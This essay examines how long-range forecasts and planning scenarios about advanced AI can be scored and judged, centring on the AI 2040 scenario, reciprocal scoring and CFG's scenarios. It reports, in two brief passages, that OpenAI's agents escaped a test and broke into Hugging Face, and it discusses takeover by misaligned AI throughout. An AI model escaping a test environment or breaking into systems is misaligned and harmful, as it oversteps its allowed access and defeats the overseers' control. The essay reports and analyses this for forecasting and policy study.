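Superforecasters earned their reputation in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, where most forecasts were made one to six months ahead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on early questions was almost unrelated to how much risk they saw by 2100. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range answers read "more like opinion polls" than forecasts.

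Short-range questions may not test what matters in long-range forecasts. Suppose a world-changing event has a 2% chance of happening each year. Ada gives it 0%, while Ben correctly gives it 2%. On a one-year question, Ben's expected Brier score is better by only 0.02², or 0.0004, which is too small for any tournament to detect. Over 25 years, the chance of the event is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. If Ada still says 0% and Ben says 40%, his advantage is about 0.16, some 400 times larger. Ada could therefore have an excellent record on one-year questions for years and still forecast poorly for 2050.

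Forecasting skill can last when the same causes keep determining outcomes. The nuclear specialists who made forecasts in 1988 and 1997 were more accurate than the other forecasters at five years, and their lead was larger at 25. Their better record didn't help with the most distant questions, though, because in 1997 the specialists and the other forecasters gave almost the same chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 50 years (29% and 30%) and within 100 years (40% and 42%).

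Readers can at least check now whether a person's forecasts are consistent. If someone gives an event a 10% chance in the next five years and thinks the risk is constant, she should give it 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who started at 10% or more usually raised their estimates too little for longer periods, and that the nuclear specialists came closest to the constant-risk formula. The risk from AI is unlikely to be constant, but a forecaster who gives takeover a 10% chance by 2031 and 12% by 2051 should be able to explain why most of the risk comes before 2031.

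### When nobody may be left to keep score

The forecasters of 1997 also disagreed about nuclear war over shorter horizons. The specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years and the others gave it 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better, but their lead on this question depends on that single outcome. If there had been a war by 2007, they would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 against 0.73 over the 10- and 25-year questions combined.

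Forecasts of AI takeover are even harder to score. Sarma and colleagues note that even AGI forecasts have too few resolved cases for calibration, and takeover forecasts have none. If takeover killed everyone, nobody could score the forecasts that had warned of it. People could then only calculate scores in futures without a takeover, where a forecast of 0% gets the lowest, and therefore best, Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% would score 0.09 by saying so and a perfect 0 by saying 0%. The Brier score would no longer be a proper scoring rule, because forecasters could improve their scores by reporting a lower probability than they believe. A sceptic could have a perfect record up to 2040 whether takeover was impossible or going to happen in 2041.

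A gradual takeover might leave people alive to score the forecast. But they would have to agree that the takeover had happened, and they might depend on AIs for the evidence.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked specialists in 2020 what research on AI forecasting should tackle, checking forecasts that have not fully resolved was among the top priorities. In 2021 Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed a partial solution called *reciprocal scoring*. It works as follows:

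1. Organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters who don't communicate with each other.
2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. Organisers reward her for how close she comes, which they can calculate the same day.

If she thinks the other group is skilled and is trying to be accurate, her best guess at its answer is usually her own best guess at the truth. So she has a reason to research the question properly, even if nobody will know the answer for a century.

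Karger and his colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon have answers. Forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the events themselves. The researchers also used the method to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Those estimates can't be fully checked against outcomes, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other policies. The Forecasting Research Institute then used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions in its 2022 tournament.

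The evidence shows that the method can make people try as hard as they do under ordinary scoring. But the questions with known answers were short-range, so the results don't show that skilled groups are right about distant events.

The method fails when both groups make the same mistake. Under a squared penalty, a forecaster does best by stating the median she expects from the other group, even if she thinks that median is wrong. Suppose she has good reasons to believe in a 20% chance of takeover but expects the other group to say 2%. If she is right about the group, she gets no penalty for saying 2% and a penalty of 0.18², or about 0.03, for saying 20%. The method would discourage her from revealing what the others had missed.

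Forecasters do make such shared mistakes. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad was very low, but AI went on to win it. Someone who had predicted that median exactly would still have received a perfect reciprocal score.

The result also depends on who is in the groups. Two groups drawn from the concerned side of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk could score well by agreeing on about 20%, and two groups of its sceptics could score well by agreeing on about 0.12%. Pairing a concerned group with a sceptical one would not fix this. A sceptic who knows her opponents' views would answer 20% and still believe 0.12%, so her score would measure how well she understands them rather than whether either side is right.

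Organisers can reduce these problems by asking each person separately for their own belief and including some questions that will resolve soon. If both groups are wrong in the same direction on the early questions, readers should trust their agreement about 2100 less. Even if both do well, they may share a mistake that only a distant question would expose.

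## What scenarios are for, and how publishing one changes what happens

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 for decades, but a scenario set in 2050 is useful much sooner if it helps someone make a better plan. Similarly, a fire drill can be useful even if there is never a fire. It fails if people still can't find the exit, or if it takes time they needed for a more urgent problem, such as a flooding basement.

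People who offer a scenario as a forecast claim that the future will resemble it, and they are wrong if it doesn't. People who offer a *planning scenario* claim that thinking it through will lead to better decisions, whether or not it happens. A planning scenario fails if its events couldn't happen together, if its plan wouldn't work even when everyone followed it, or if preparing for it isn't worth the money and effort.

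### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026 and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". It describes, year by year, how the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, which was roughly the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo, one of his five co-authors, expects it sooner.

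In the story, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American election. The next year the president proposes a deal to China, which accepts. The owners of large data centres declare their chips, and all new training stops while inspectors install monitoring devices. Research resumes in 2030, with companies publishing how they train their models. AI matches the best human experts in 2035, and the countries pause there to work on alignment. In 2040 they start moving carefully towards superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the writers assumed America would choose wisely but required other countries to behave believably.

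*AI 2040* recommends a plan and predicts what would follow if governments carried it out, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario (Hamamoto, 2026). The scenario's authors also estimated how likely the United States is to take each of several courses of action, and Lifland estimated how each would turn out.

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance that it happens (range of five authors) | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI, if tried (Lifland) |
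|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI to gain time for safety work | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

Some of these figures have already changed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In an August interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the host gave Kokotajlo's revised odds as 18% for Plan A, up from 15%, and 20% for Plan D, down from 30%.

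A low chance of adoption doesn't count against a plan. If publishing the scenario made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, then by Lifland's figures the chance of avoiding takeover would rise by 0.01 × (72 − 25), or about half a percentage point. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and nobody will be able to check most of them, because the United States can follow only one course from 2029.

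### Which of its claims someone could check

| Claim in *AI 2040* | When someone could check it | Does the plan have to happen first? |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes an AI transparency law in 2027 | End of 2027 | No |
| AI is the biggest issue in the American election | November 2028 | No |
| Data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget | End of 2028 | No |
| Engineers can develop devices that verify what a data centre is doing | One or two years after work starts, on Alexander's estimate | No |
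| Governments can locate about 99% of AI computing power | Now, on a sample of chips | Only for a full count |
| The economy grows by about 50% in 2032 | 2033 | Yes |
| AIs as good as top experts stay under control during a long pause | Late 2030s | Yes |

The first three claims test the team's forecast for the next two years more than the plan. Kokotajlo said the team wasn't confident about the election, and even if AI turned out to be a minor issue in 2028, that wouldn't make a deal with China a bad idea.

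The share of chips that governments can find matters much more, because a country could use hidden chips to build superintelligence in secret. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that research goes about three times faster with ten times as much computing power, and ten times faster with a hundred times as much. Speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of computing power, which gives:

time with hidden chips = time with all chips ÷ √(share hidden)

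Suppose it takes one year to get from automated AI research to superintelligence using all of the world's AI chips. A secret project with 1% of the chips would need about ten years, and one with 10% would need about three. In the scenario, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Alexander puts the figure at 1.5% and reports that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade, but the formula behind the estimates above gives about eight years.

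Governments could test this part of the plan without a treaty by picking a few thousand chips from sales records and trying to find them. If they couldn't find 10% of the chips, the deal would gain far less time than its authors hope. The team's *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and invites others to write scenarios with different assumptions.

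### What the writing can reveal

Someone who has to describe 2034 is more likely than someone repeating a slogan such as "make a deal with China" to ask what happens to the chips if the deal breaks down. By then the world might have a hundred times as much computing power as when the deal began, so by Kokotajlo's rule a new race would run ten times faster. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each country could easily seize the other's chips, so each would destroy its own first.

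It is harder to show that nobody had asked the question before. In the comments on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI 2040*, someone who co-wrote the 2025 proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction complained that the scenario had used a closely related idea without citing it.

Writing can also expose a missing step. In a 2025 draft of its next scenario, the team had America and China agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. It noticed that much of the technology needed to verify a pause didn't exist, so it added an earlier crash programme to develop it. Another problem remained in the published scenario, *AI 2040*, which has no serious American regulation before the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this was a possible regret, because America could probably regulate its own companies more easily than it could reach a deal, and would then have a better chance of reaching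 one. In August the team published tentative proposals for such regulation.

A detailed scenario also lets critics dispute specifics that a general proposal such as "stop AI" leaves out. *AI 2040* includes a Plan S, a complete halt to frontier AI development, in which chip factories may still expand slowly. A commenter argued that this expansion was a mistake, because a larger stock of chips would make AI development faster and more dangerous when the halt ended, and suggested shrinking chip production and banning research into more efficient chips.

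Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI under Plan C at about 70%, while their co-author Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 20%. They can therefore agree on the events of a story and still differ greatly about how it ends.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project calls this way of testing a policy *scenario scrutiny*. The policy's supporters write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, and look for places where they had to write something implausible to make it work. Kokotajlo thinks many plans fail this test. He would apply it equally to people who expect to muddle through, since they also need to describe how that would happen.

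Readers can check whether a scenario has a government or company acting against its own interests. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader objected that real leaders often do this, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. A member of the team replied that relying on such behavior counts against a plan but doesn't rule it out. A plan may rely on an irrational president, he or she said, if its authors can explain why the president would be irrational in the way they need. Another reader wanted scenarios to state who has the authority to decide and who can overrule them, since a plan for a pause is weak if nobody has the power to enforce it.

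The weakness of scenario scrutiny is that one team writes every side's moves. Kokotajlo also wants policymakers to hold war games, in which someone else plays the opponent and tries to break the plan. A war game can expose a flaw, but planners may still ignore it. Kokotajlo's example of a war game is the one the Japanese navy held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. As he tells it, the officer playing the Americans had their fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle.

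### Starting from variables instead of a story

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank behind *Advanced AI*, began with a list of 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, rather than with a story. It kept the nine that it thought depended least on one another and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, the answer for "Automated AI R&D" is yes if AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster, and the answer for "Clear front-runner" is yes if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

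Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted the rest into about ten groups, and drafted a year-by-year story for each. After comments from 20 outside experts and further changes, it had five scenarios, each with two endings. In CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one dominant developer or several competing ones build it. CFG admits it hasn't defined these two dimensions precisely.

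This method makes it harder to overlook a possibility within the nine chosen questions, but the results depend heavily on the rules for discarding combinations. One rule excludes an arms race between America and China without automated AI research, because CFG thought AI wouldn't become urgent enough for national security without it. That removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. CFG counts it as an arms race once both governments have launched a big project to outpace the other, such as an investment of over $10 billion. If they do so before AI can triple the speed of research, CFG will have ruled out what actually happened, so a set of planning scenarios can fail even if none of them was a forecast.

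CFG also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought these were plausible but less relevant to policymakers. A reader therefore can't estimate the chance of disaster by counting how many of the ten endings are bad. CFG considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each one separately.

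The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues similarly advises governments to prepare for plausible cases with serious consequences. Having several scenarios helps because officials can look for measures that are useful in more than one. Tracking AI chips would help to verify a treaty and to enforce export controls, and it would cost fairly little if AI progress stalled, whereas sabotaging China's data centres might gain time in one scenario and start a war in another.

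### Forecasts that help to bring themselves about

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to once every two years. By the 1990s chipmakers and their suppliers were using "Moore's law" as a schedule, drawing up joint roadmaps of what had to be ready by which year. The trend lasted partly because companies worked to meet the forecast, though they could do so only because it was physically achievable.

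Some critics worry that AI scenarios could work the same way. The researcher Richard Ngo argues that the AI Futures Project's writing reinforces the idea of a race with China. If officials become convinced that a race is under way, they may start racing. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, and that the team wrote about the race because people in Washington already thought in those terms.

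A second worry is that AI models trained on internet text might learn to imitate the AIs in stories that deceive people and take over. The AI Futures Project rejected this worry in a 2025 post, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Researchers could test it by training two otherwise identical models, one without such stories, and comparing how often each deceives its users.

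Scenarios also influence other scenarios. Kokotajlo mentioned one called "Europe 2031" that was clearly inspired by *AI 2027*, and CFG used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power to help set upper limits for its own. If several scenarios published since 2025 have AI automating research at about the same time, some of that agreement may come from copying.

### Warnings that prevent what they describe

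On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a forecast titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. On the same day it published a proposal it called a first step towards "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the most advanced AI development. If governments adopt enough of its proposals, the forecast will be wrong, which the group would presumably welcome.

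A forecaster can try to allow for the effect of her own warning. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody expects it, and every ten percentage points in her published forecast lead to precautions that cut the chance by five. If she publishes 40%, the chance falls to 20% and her forecast is too high. If she publishes 20%, it falls only to 30% and her forecast is too low. The forecast that matches its own effect is the solution of:

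p = 0.4 − 0.5p

This gives p ≈ 27%. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that an election forecast can remain correct after it is published, as long as the public's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. But publishing 27% leaves the world in more danger than publishing 40% would. A forecaster who mainly wants to prevent the disaster therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and readers who suspect this will discount her warnings.

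It is hard to tell whether a warning had any effect. In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to slow the automation of AI research. *AI 2040* had appeared a few weeks earlier, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the same month, and the break-in seems the more likely cause. A fairer test of a scenario's influence would be to give it to a random half of a group of officials and ask the whole group about their plans some months later, though this would measure only what they intended to do.

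### "If nobody slows development"

A forecast can turn out false because people heeded it as a warning. A forecaster can avoid this by adding a condition. "AI will automate coding by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development" doesn't become false when a government slows development. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described its forecasts as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". The title of its November update omits this condition, so someone who reads only the title may take it as an unconditional forecast.

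A reader can turn a conditional forecast into a plain one by weighing both cases:

P(event) = P(no slowdown) × P(event given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(event given slowdown)

If a slowdown has a 60% chance, and automated coding by the end of 2027 has a 50% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, then the overall chance of automated coding by that date is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 32%. Two people can accept the same conditional forecast and still disagree about what will happen if only one of them expects governments to act.

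If the condition fails, a missed prediction no longer shows whether the forecast was right. Taken literally, the AI Futures Project's condition has already failed. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models. Companies also never work at the limit of what is feasible, so taken literally, the condition could never hold and nobody could test the forecast.

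A judge could instead extend the deadline to allow for each pause. If every leading company stops for six months, the deadline moves by six months. If only the leader stops, the deadline should move by no more than its lead over its nearest rival, which would soon reach the same point anyway. *AI 2027* put that lead at no more than two months among American companies. Under this rule, a long pause at OpenAI alone would move a deadline at the end of 2027 to the end of February 2028 at the latest. The rule is a little harsh, because a company may need time to restart and its rivals may also become more cautious, but it would prevent a pause of two weeks from excusing a forecast that was wrong by years.

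Forecasters also need a rule for counting hits. If AI automates coding by the predicted date despite a pause, the forecaster will reasonably claim success, because the pause made that date harder to meet. But if she counts every hit and excuses every miss that follows a slowdown, no result after a slowdown can count against her. A fair record would list the excused misses next to the hits.

### Whether "planning" is an excuse

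In *AI 2040*, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032. Hamamoto writes that James Pethokoukis, of the American Enterprise Institute think tank, doubted that any realistic scenario could include such growth without becoming "science fantasy". A critic might add that labeling the scenario a policy recommendation makes matters worse, because the authors can publish startling numbers and then say they were only making a recommendation.

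The authors answer that the label covers only the choice to adopt the plan. They present the consequences as predictions, though they admit they are unsure of the economic figures and say their case doesn't depend on the details. The distinction is reasonable, but the predictions start from a choice the authors consider unlikely. If Kokotajlo's revised estimate of 18% is right, there is an 82% chance that the plan won't be adopted and nobody will be able to check the predictions directly.

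Readers can test the growth figure in another way. Kokotajlo argues that once machines can do almost any job more cheaply than people, the economy can grow as fast as factories can build more machines. That argument doesn't depend on a treaty, and growth should be at least as fast if AI development races ahead without one. If AIs match top experts at nearly everything by 2031, robots are cheap, no government limits their use, and the economy still grows by only 5% a year, then the economic model behind the figure is wrong, whether or not anyone adopted Plan A.

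Calling a scenario a forecast causes a different misunderstanding. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog accused Kokotajlo of having told everyone there were one or two years left. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable, because the team had always given a range of dates with medians later than 2027. The reader replied that many people had taken the year in the title as a confident prediction, and suggested showing the team's changing forecast on the front page. *AI 2040* also has a year in its title, but that year results from a policy its authors don't expect anyone to adopt.

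Judging a plan also requires considering the harm it would do if its premise were false. Alexander concedes that if AI is going to produce only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and the plan doesn't matter. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that it would still matter, because a slowdown would delay those inventions for no benefit. The plan could meet this objection by specifying a level of AI ability and a date, and dropping the recommended deal if AI hasn't reached that level by then.
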